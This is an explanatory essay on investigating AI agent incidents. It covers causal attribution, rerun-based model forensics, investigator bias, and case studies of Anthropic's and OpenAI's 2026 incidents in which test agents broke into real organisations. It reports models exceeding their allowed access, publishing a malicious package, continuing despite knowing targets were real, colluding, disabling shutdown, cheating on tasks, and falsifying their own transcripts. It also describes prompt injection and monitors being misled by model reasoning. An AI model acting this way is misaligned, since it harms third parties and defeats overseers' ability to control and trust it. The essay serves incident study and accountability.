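# Who should investigate AI agent incidents, and how to keep the finding of cause honest

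## What an investigator of an AI agent incident has to find out

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments, with little human input. Most agents consist of a large language model and ordinary software around it, called scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions the model specifies and feeds back the results, repeating this loop until the task ends. The stored record of a run, called a transcript, contains the instructions, the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text the model writes before it acts. Investigators rely on it heavily, although it may not reflect what drives the action.

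An incident is an event in which an agent's actions cause harm or breach the limits on what it may do. A near miss is an event in which they almost do. After an incident, an investigator has to work out which factors produced it and how much each contributed. That finding, called a causal attribution, affects who makes repairs, who pays, and whether the agent returns to service.

Take an invented case. A wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An email arrives with an invoice that looks like a regular supplier's but gives a new bank account. The agent pays $40,000 into the account, which belongs to a fraudster. All of the following may be true:

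- The agent paid because the fraudster forged an invoice.
- It paid because the model did not compare the account number with the one on file.
- It paid because the scaffolding passed the text of an unknown email to the model without any warning.
- It paid because the wholesaler had switched off human approval for payments under $50,000.
- It paid because the developer had trained the model to finish tasks rather than stop and ask.

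Each statement names a cause by an ordinary test, since without that factor the wholesaler would probably still have its money. An investigator could therefore hold the wholesaler responsible for the loss by reporting only the missing approval step, or the developer by reporting only the model's training, without saying anything false. Asking for each factor's share doesn't fix this, because the factors interact. If approval had been switched on, a clerk might have caught the forgery, and the model's training would have made no difference that day.

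### Who can investigate

Six kinds of organisation might investigate the invoice case. They differ in what they can see and in which findings would help or hurt them.

| Investigator | What it can usually see | Answers that help it | Answers that hurt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, which trains the model | Training records, the full chain of thought, the model itself | The wholesaler removed a safeguard; the fraud would have fooled anyone | The model has a fault that reaches every customer |
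| Vendor, which sells the agent product | Scaffolding code and product logs | The model erred; the customer chose unsafe settings | The product let untrusted text through |
| Deployer, which uses the agent (here the wholesaler) | Its own settings, emails and accounts | The product or the model was defective, which supports a claim for compensation | Its own staff switched off approval |
| Evaluator, which tests the model | Its test results and whatever access the developer grants | The cause lies outside what it tested | Its tests should have caught the fault |
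| Insurer | The policy and the claim file | The policy excludes the cause, or another company is liable | The policy covers the cause |
| Government | Whatever the law lets it demand | A company broke an existing rule | Its own rules or supervision had a gap |

These stakes follow from each party's position, and having a stake does not show that anyone has distorted a finding. A party may also have less obvious reasons to prefer a particular finding. A developer that markets itself on candour may improve its reputation by finding a serious fault in its own model, and a government that wants new powers over AI companies may prefer an alarming cause to a mundane one.

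The parties with a lot to lose also tend to hold the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) compares three arrangements for reporting incidents. Public databases run by civil society groups can accept reports about any company, but they lack logs because they depend on news stories and voluntary submissions. Developers have the logs, the documentation and the model, but they keep their methods of analysis mostly private and have little incentive to share what they find. Governments can compel disclosure, though regulators may lack the technical expertise to use what they receive.

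### Three types of cause, and the records that separate them

The same paper offers the most developed scheme for sorting the causes of agent incidents. It borrows from a classification that aviation investigators use, which runs from an unsafe act, such as a pilot's error, back through the surrounding conditions and supervision to the organisation's practices. Ezell and colleagues propose three types of factor for agents.

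System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: training data and human feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding. Even the developer can find it hard to identify which of them caused a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined.

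Contextual factors are specific to a deployment. They include an unclear or conflicting task, tools that fail or that give the agent more power than it needs, and missing, false or malicious information. A common example of malicious information is a prompt injection, which is text in a web page or email with instructions that divert the agent from the user's task.

Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the incident. The agent may fail to notice an input (observation), misread what it means (understanding), choose badly among courses of action (decision-making) or carry out a sound choice incorrectly (action execution). Ezell and colleagues use the term only for observable flaws in output or behaviour and do not claim that the agent has a human-like mind. They also treat these errors as consequences of system and contextual factors, so an investigation that finds "the model overlooked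 the account number" still has to find which of those factors led to the error.

In the invoice case, the forged email is a contextual factor, the training is a system factor, and the unchecked account number is a cognitive error, probably of observation. The approval step is harder to classify. Its code is in the scaffolding, which makes it a system factor and points to the vendor, but the wholesaler switched it off for its own deployment, which makes it a contextual factor and points to the wholesaler. Ezell and colleagues accept that the distinction can be unclear and advise analysts to choose the category that best helps them find a remedy. That is sensible advice for an engineer, but it also lets an investigator who favors one party choose the category that makes the other pay for the remedy.

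To tell system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors apart, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. Records of changes to the model and the scaffolding help identify system factors. The user's prompts, outside content and the state of the tools help identify contextual ones. To identify cognitive errors, the investigator needs the model's chain of thought, responses and actions, with their time stamps and identifiers, and enough access to run the same version of the model again. Outsiders often have none of these. The records may also be deleted. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it.

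*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites a scheme that sorts the traces an agent leaves into context, configuration, execution, model interaction and scheduling. *FALC* (2026), which models the life cycle of an AI system for forensics, advises investigators to search for traces from every stage, not only the one they suspect.

Public information explains only part of what went wrong in EchoLeak, a security flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant give away confidential data without any action by the user. Ezell and colleagues could conclude from the published advisories that the scaffolding had not filtered the malicious input. They could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted request, or had identified them as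 malicious and complied anyway.

### Model forensics

Model forensics, the study of why a model took a particular action, addresses the question that EchoLeak left open. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* bases the field on a distinction between misalignment and mistake. A harmful act is misalignment if the model knew that the act went against what its users or developer intended, and a mistake if it did not. The distinction affects which fix will work. Suppose a coding agent deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was trying to make the program faster and misjudged what the code was for, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter.

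The words "knew" and "meant" need care when applied to a model, because one part of its computation may represent a fact that another part doesn't use, and human motives may be a poor guide to how it behaves. The essay therefore treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations.

An action alone rarely reveals the motive, because many motives fit the same action. The essay collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 received search results containing fake defamatory material about its developer, Anthropic, and gave the user made-up results instead. This looked like deception, but Anthropic concluded that the model had taken the material for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore. In another, models solving mathematics problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, but stopped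 once their instructions made clear that shutdown took priority.

The list is a persuasive warning against hasty conclusions, but it is weak evidence of how often the innocent explanation is correct, because its compilers chose the cases to support that warning. Three of the ten explanations come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Some of the explanations are also only partly innocent. One of Anthropic's three is an "overzealous drive" to finish the user's task, which could do a lot of damage.

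To find out why an agent acted as it did, investigators first read its chain of thought for hypotheses, then test them by rerunning the transcript. They start from a point before the harmful act, change one thing, and let the model continue. Because a model's output varies from run to run, they repeat this many times and count how often the act recurs with and without the change. In the invoice case, an investigator might delete the email's demand for same-day payment. If the agent then paid far less often, the time pressure influenced its decision to pay.

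*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear, small-scale example. Google's model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min" but did not serve as a maximum and a minimum. After the researchers' system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The system ran thousands of such investigations, at roughly $1 to $2 each when it used a leading model as the investigator. But the researchers count only the measured effects of the edits as established, and regard many of the written explanations as probably incomplete or partly wrong. Their prompts were mostly ordinary chat conversations of at most 8,000 characters, and a long agent run contains far more that could be changed.

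A case study of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes closer to an agent incident. It is one of six in the paper *Model Incrimination*, and the warning-shot essay summarises it. The researchers asked the model to add an automatic check to a software library, so that nobody could commit a change (save it to the project's history) until the code passed a type checker, a program that looks for mismatched kinds of data. They also asked it to commit a small marker file. The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the model's own commit. The model could either fix all the errors or commit its file using a workaround that violated the instructions. It chose a workaround in 13% of runs. In its chain of thought, it often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

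The researchers first asked whether the model was taking the shortcut deliberately. If it was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall steadily as they reduced the number. If it instead believed that it ought to leave the errors alone, it should sometimes give that advice when they presented the situation as somebody else's problem, but it never did. Both results point to a real tendency to avoid work.

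The researchers then asked whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove of the shortcut. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the shortcut, and a broad one, which would catch it. A model with something to hide should choose the narrow review more often after a shortcut than after an honest run. The researchers never saw this pattern and concluded that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They acknowledged that its absence proves little, because the model might have suspected a test, found the choice confusing, or had some other motive not to cover up. The definition of misalignment raises a further problem, because a model could know that it was breaking an instruction, think its own way better, and see no reason to hide anything. Such a model would pass the concealment test and still count as misaligned. In some of its reasoning,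 Kimi called its approach "more proper than the user's", which at least leaves that possibility open.

One motive can also hide the effect of another. In *why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked a related model, Kimi K2.5, to improve a pitch to investors, and gave it a file showing that the company's main client used the company's product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed the problem in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content cut the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change, and the rate approached zero only when the researchers removed several factors together. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself but did have one once other motives were removed, so an investigator who tested one factor at a time would have dismissed the location. The model's stated reasons were also a poor guide, because the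 factor it cited most was not the one with the largest effect.

All of this assumes that investigators can recreate the incident. They need at least the transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. If the agent used live websites, those may have since changed or disappeared, but another model can imitate them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran a real incident this way for the UK AI Security Institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, and acknowledge that much of their evidence comes from the reasoning and answers of the models under study. Imitation also makes the results harder to interpret. When Anthropic reproduced security incidents involving its own models in a simulation, the models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were correct, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the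 real world.

### Conflict of interest and cognitive bias

A conflict of interest or a cognitive bias can lead an investigator to a wrong finding. A conflict of interest is a stake in the finding, or dependence on someone who has one. A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement that people usually don't notice in themselves and can make without any stake in the finding.

Removing an investigator's conflict of interest does not remove bias, and the reverse is also true. Suppose the wholesaler and the vendor agree on an outside expert with no ties to either. Before she opens the transcript, the vendor's engineer briefs her and mentions that the model "does this sometimes". She has nothing to gain from blaming the model, but she now starts reading with the suspicion that it was at fault. Now suppose the vendor investigates instead, and guards against bias by not telling its analysts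 how the run ended and having two of them work separately. Their judgement may be excellent, but the vendor still decides which logs they get and whether anyone outside reads their conclusion.

Contextual bias is a shift in an expert's judgement caused by information the question does not require. The best-known experiments on it concern fingerprint examiners. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Model forensics is vulnerable to confirmation bias because the investigator chooses which changes to test, and a hypothesis cannot be refuted if nobody tests it.

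Hindsight bias makes an event look more predictable to people who know that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). His participants read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. Fischhoff did not tell one group the ending, and told each of the other groups that a different ending had occurred. He then asked everyone how likely each ending had been, given the account. People who had not been told the ending put the likelihood of a British victory at about 34% on average, compared with about 57% for people told it had happened. False endings had a similar effect. In a further experiment, the bias persisted even when he asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the ending.

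Outcome bias affects how people judge the quality of a decision, rather than how predictable they think its outcome was. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their results. In one, a surgeon decided to perform a heart operation with a known risk of death, and the patient either recovered or died. The students had all the information the surgeon had, but they still rated the decision as better when the patient lived. Those the researchers asked said that outcomes should not count in such a rating.

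The participants in these experiments were not professional investigators, so applying the results to agent incidents requires a modest inference. The new account number on the invoice looks like an obvious warning after the fraud, but the agent may have handled dozens of genuine account changes earlier that week. Someone investigating an agent, unlike someone investigating a human clerk, can rerun it on a mixture of genuine and forged invoices and count how often it pays, instead of guessing how foreseeable the payment was. The count does not settle how severely she should judge the behaviour. If the account had turned out to be genuine, probably no one would have investigated the same unchecked payment.

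## Anthropic investigates its own models, July and September 2026

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that several of its Claude models had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The company investigated the break-ins itself, and on July 30 it published a finding that attributed them mainly to the set-up of the tests. On September 9 it published a second finding, which said that the models' behaviour was also at fault and that the company had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

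The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information, called the flag. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for Anthropic, had invented fictional companies for the models to attack. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a misconfiguration they did have it, and the prompt set no limits on where they could look for the flag. The July report described three incidents:

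- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It attacked that company in four separate runs, and in the most aggressive of them it copied users' data and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
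- An internal research model lost its target when the test shut the machine down on schedule. It went looking for the target elsewhere and broke into an unrelated organisation's system, but stopped when it recognised a real company.

### A finding of cause in seven days

Anthropic started to search its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company. It found the three incidents the next day and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It argued that the models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for part of the exercise because the prompt had told them they were offline. It had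 seen no model pursue a goal of its own.

Much of the evidence against this finding was in the same report. Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and had carried on. Mythos 5 had written early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026. Anthropic conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed. In early August the news site Forkast accepted that the infrastructure had failed but wrote that the behavioural data "tells a more complicated story". A careful reader could reach that view from the published facts, but would have needed the transcripts and the models to test another explanation.

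The July finding suited Anthropic, because a misconfigured test is usually easier to repair than a model. The company also had investors to consider, since it had announced in June that it had confidentially filed to go public, CFO Dive reported. Even so, Anthropic did not push the blame onto Irregular, and promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It attributes the weak analysis to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. That explains why the evidence was thin, but Anthropic could have published the facts and left the cause open. Instead it took what the models wrote in the transcripts at face value, which was both the easiest reading and the least harmful to the company.

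The law firm Lowenstein Sandler passed the finding on to clients and warned that it "should not narrow the governance lesson too far". The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry of September 1, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), also gave the misconfigured test environments as the cause.

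By that date Anthropic had already changed its position. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment and cited the incidents, although the company thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed two faults in the models alongside the operational failure. The company was still tentative about these faults and said it had not yet established how far the models knew they were on the real internet.

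### The incident that the first search missed

The July search covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic believed that a model could have reached the internet. Because there were so many, Anthropic had AI agents search them. In August, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that the July set had left out. It was assembling transcripts at the time for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was to investigate the incidents. One of the additional runs contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, about three months before the earliest of the others.

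In that run an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It then broke into a third party's machine, which it described as part of the exercise, and tried to give up seven more times along the way. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the others and finds it less worrying. It also best fits the July explanation, since a working exit command would probably have prevented it.

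Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known cases is a useful check on the method, but four cases are too few to estimate how many it would miss. (The four do not include a break-in during a British government test, the subject of Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).)

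On September 2, Congressman Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about the company's reply to an earlier letter. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had neither released its logs nor said whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident a week later. The company has said that it identified the missed transcripts in August, but it has not said when it found the break-in among them, so it is unclear whether it could have answered Casar sooner.

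### What changed in September

The September report still gave the misconfiguration as the immediate cause, but added two faults in the models: biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning meant interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justified what the model was already doing. Recklessness meant continuing the task even when this could cause harm.

| | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
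| Time since the search began | 7 days | 48 days |
| Incidents | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs |
| Evidence of why the models acted | Their actions and written reasoning | The same, plus follow-up questions, edited reruns, tool outputs shown in isolation, and measurements inside the models |
| Main cause | The set-up of the tests | The set-up of the tests, biased reasoning and recklessness |
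| Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation | Sincere, and arguably reasonable | Biased, and perhaps not sincere |
| The research model's decision to stop | A hopeful sign about newer models | Possibly luck |
| Goals beyond the assigned task | No evidence | No evidence |

Anthropic openly withdrew its July claim about what the models had believed, saying it had relied only on the models' own statements about their beliefs. It calls both new faults misalignment, though the word is an awkward fit if misalignment requires the model to know it was acting against its developer's intentions. The researchers found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading in its reasoning. Some of the difference between the two reports may therefore come from a broader use of the word.

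### Testing what the models wrote

The researchers first reread Mythos 5's chain of thought. At action 81 of 1,881, the model wrote that a defence against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet", but at action 82 it rejected the idea. They found only three clear remarks of this kind, which they report as 1% of all actions. Three is far less than 1% of 1,881, so the percentage presumably excludes many actions. In 72% of cases the model described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address whether it was real.

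To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, the researchers showed the output of each action to a fresh copy of the model, without anything that had come before. They asked the copy whether the output was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. The copies labelled 79% of the outputs as real.

The 79% and 1% figures are not fully comparable, because the fresh copies had to answer the question every time, while the original model commented only when it chose to. Allowing for this hardly narrows the gap, since the original model chose "simulated" almost every time it took a position. A bigger problem is that the fresh copies lacked context the original model had, including Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access. A copy that has not read that statement has less reason to suspect a simulation. The gap therefore measures the effect of everything the model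 had read and written up to that point, and cannot by itself separate a bias towards finishing the task from trust in a false instruction.

Follow-up questions help with this. The researchers cut the transcript at many points and asked the model at each one whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible effect. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. The false instruction stayed the same throughout the run while evidence of a real internet grew, so trust in the instruction does not explain the fall. The model's own earlier statements may have reinforced its belief that its actions would not affect real systems. The system condensed the long record twice, and the figure dropped after the first time but jumped to about 40% after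 the second.

The answers also depended on who might read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it backed away from that in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its plan in only 7%. But the researchers found that small changes in wording altered the answers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

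The next experiment tested whether the model acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation. The researchers reran the transcript from action 67, where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%, though it should have fallen if the belief had been driving the behaviour. In one rerun, the model noted that the package index looked real and wrote "proceeding regardless".

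This is the most serious evidence against the July account, but the added signs may not have weakened the model's belief much. A model that writes "this might be real" can still think it unlikely. When the researchers asked at the end of such reruns whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the share of answers that acknowledged an effect rose only from 10% to 17%, with overlapping margins of error. When they inserted an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. So the model's behaviour depended on what it believed, but stopping it took far more evidence than Anthropic wants.

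A reminder of the rules had a similarly fragile effect. When the last thing Mythos 5 read was a message restricting it to the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns. When three of its own turns came between the message and the harmful step, it stopped in 40%.

The same techniques gave different results for the other two models. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69% of unedited reruns, and in about 67% when the researchers added a registration record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and a forceful note from the operator cut it to zero. So this model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, but it almost never checked whether it did. When asked directly, it claimed to have permission 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had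 granted it, the model always admitted that it had none.

The research model had provided the July report's most hopeful evidence, because it was the newest of the three models and the only one to stop on its own. That single outcome made it look more cautious than it was. When the researchers replayed the moment when it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It might have stopped eventually if the reruns had been longer, but the researchers are unsure how likely that is.

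Another rerun supports part of the July finding. The researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. It then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The original test did not offer this option, so the test's design, as well as the open connection, was a cause of the break-in.

Finally, the researchers looked for activity inside the models that contradicted what the models wrote. Their main tool describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the tool's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. Some descriptions of its internal activity while answering questions read like self-justification, such as "building a justification for continuing". But the tool can produce false descriptions, and that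 phrase would also fit a model that was writing out an argument for continuing and had no hidden doubt. Anthropic treats these results as suggestive at most.

Of these methods, Anthropic's researchers trust the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. Both depend on the model giving an honest and accurate account of itself. The reruns and internal measurements don't, but they need more interpretation, and the researchers used other language models to sort much of the output.

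An automated reviewer had made the same mistake as the July investigators. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to one of its monitors, a Claude model that checks transcripts for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed that reasoning. The reasoning had led the monitor to classify the activity as harmless.

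### Self-correction without an outside check

In its September investigation, Anthropic found things that an outsider would have struggled to find. It searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause, but it disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle blocked its task. The other was trained without these exercises and was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its results on alignment tests were only slightly worse, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake and believes that this probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about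 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the version Anthropic had chosen.

A company interested only in protecting itself would probably not have volunteered this. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected two errors that had made the incidents look worse than they were. It had overstated how long the package was available, and had said the research model got into several neighbouring systems when it got into one.

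The September report still contains conclusions that help the company. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and believes current training methods can probably correct it. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns against taking those rates at face value, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour. In July it had also claimed that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the break-ins, and Casar objected that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. When Anthropic tested the claim, it found that its filters against hacking would have stopped all three of the original incidents, but that a separate safeguard in its coding product would have blocked only 7% of the research model's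 actions.

It is also impossible to say whether Anthropic would have revised its finding without outside pressure. By September members of Congress were demanding the logs, OpenAI had published a full technical report on its own incident, and METR was preparing to investigate. The fourth incident came to light because Anthropic was gathering material for METR's investigation. But the company's own researchers ran the experiments that undermined the July finding, and they described both faults publicly on August 31, before METR had reported anything.

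When the September report appeared, no outside investigator had published a check of either finding. In July Anthropic had promised to release the Mythos 5 transcript within a week, but it released it only with the September report. It has withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations affected. Outsiders can now read what Mythos 5 did and wrote, and dispute Anthropic's interpretation. They would find it harder to repeat the reruns with an ordinary customer's access, because the filters on Anthropic's public models activate within the first 7,000 tokens (a few thousand words) of the same exercise.

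## METR and Redwood Research inside OpenAI, and METR's later work at Anthropic

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, about 700 of the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers on July 20. On July 29, about a week after disclosing the incident, it agreed to let three outside researchers study how the agents had behaved.

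Two of the three, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and joined under a contract with METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own.

OpenAI set the dates that researchers from METR and Redwood Research could study, supplied the data, and could delete non-public information from their text. The researchers chose their methods, wrote their own conclusions, and described these terms in enough detail for readers to judge them.

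### What METR asked for and what it got

On July 28, the day before the agreement, METR published its view of what an investigation of such an incident should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them in depth. Investigators would establish what the agents did and why, then trace the behaviour to its origins in training. METR thought this could take weeks or months, but that a narrower investigation could give the public some basic facts sooner.

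OpenAI initially offered two days on its premises. It invited the researchers back twice, which brought the total to six.

| What METR wanted | What the researchers got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To establish which models took part and under what conditions | Included |
| To establish how the agents' reasoning developed | Included |
| To find out whether agents deceived people or colluded | Included |
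| To find out whether they would have done worse in other circumstances | Excluded |
| To trace the behaviour to particular training runs | Excluded |
| To judge whether the planned fixes address the causes | Excluded |
| To run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete by the third visit |
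| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, since training was out of scope |

The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled METR's own: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether copies of a model worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

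The seventh question was reasonable, and the answer was yes. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into by the required method, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But Ezell and colleagues would class the test as a contextual factor and training as a system factor. The agreed list therefore allowed the outsiders to say that a flawed test had helped cause the incident, but not whether OpenAI's training had.

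OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. It also believed that the agents' unauthorised cooperation had grown out of training that taught models to work in teams. These admissions are damaging, which makes a cover-up less likely. But the outside researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job. The public has only OpenAI's account of the causes most likely to affect future models.

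The same is true of some claims that favour OpenAI. The company says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The effectiveness of safeguards was another excluded topic, as were the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs. Anthropic had made a similar claim about its own safeguards in July, and its later tests supported only part of it.

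The agreed dates also limited the investigation. The period ran from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence came from its last week. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because that was when a model first gained administrator access to a shared internal system, and July 13 because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates are sensible for defining an attack on Hugging Face, but they leave out agents' unauthorised communication during training, which began in May, and the week after July 13, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

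The outside investigators' biggest limitation may have been that they could not run the main model. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed to research after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This was an understandable precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it prevented the investigators from testing their explanations by rerunning the model's transcripts. They had to infer its motives mainly from what the agents wrote, as Anthropic had done in July.

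### How 80 transcripts became 1,300

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the researchers about 80 transcripts it had selected and about 150,000 entries from a store of messages the agents had left for one another. When the researchers asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 selected transcripts and, late on the last day, the full store of about 1.2 million entries, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

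On August 3 they sent OpenAI a proposal for much broader data, but also offered to publish with the data they had if they could explain its gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because assembling the broader data would have taken substantially more time. It also invited them back to ask how it had built the existing datasets.

OpenAI had found those roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. On their second visit, the researchers tested how much the search had missed. They took 100 random messages from the store, 15 of which concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then ran its own test with about 300 messages. It estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

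OpenAI then invited the researchers back again and selected transcripts using a simpler rule, close to one they had suggested. It searched for every agent in the test that had used the main message store between July 7 and July 13, and gave the researchers the 1,196 transcripts it found. With the earlier set, they now had about 1,300. The researchers repeated their test and traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that had produced them. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the activity.

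The additional transcripts changed the researchers' findings as well as their confidence in them. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. On the third, they could follow projects from one agent to the next, and they learned that a word they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They also discovered that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsifications, and all the ones the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

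Nothing in this history suggests that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead. A security team would naturally start with the transcripts that showed signs of a break-in, and OpenAI produced the estimate that showed how large the gap was. But this selection over-represents agents that broke in, so it can show how they did it but not reliably how many others joined, refused or only gave encouragement. The larger set let the researchers report that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message store soon joined the attack.

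The investigators noticed the gap because they could compare two records from OpenAI, the message store the agents had created and the transcripts OpenAI had selected. A message whose author was missing from the transcripts was evidence of an omission. With the transcripts alone, they could have asked OpenAI whether the set was complete but could not have measured how much was missing. An outside investigator needs to know how the company selected its evidence, and needs a second record, selected differently, to check the company's account.

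### An analyst that had taken part in the attack

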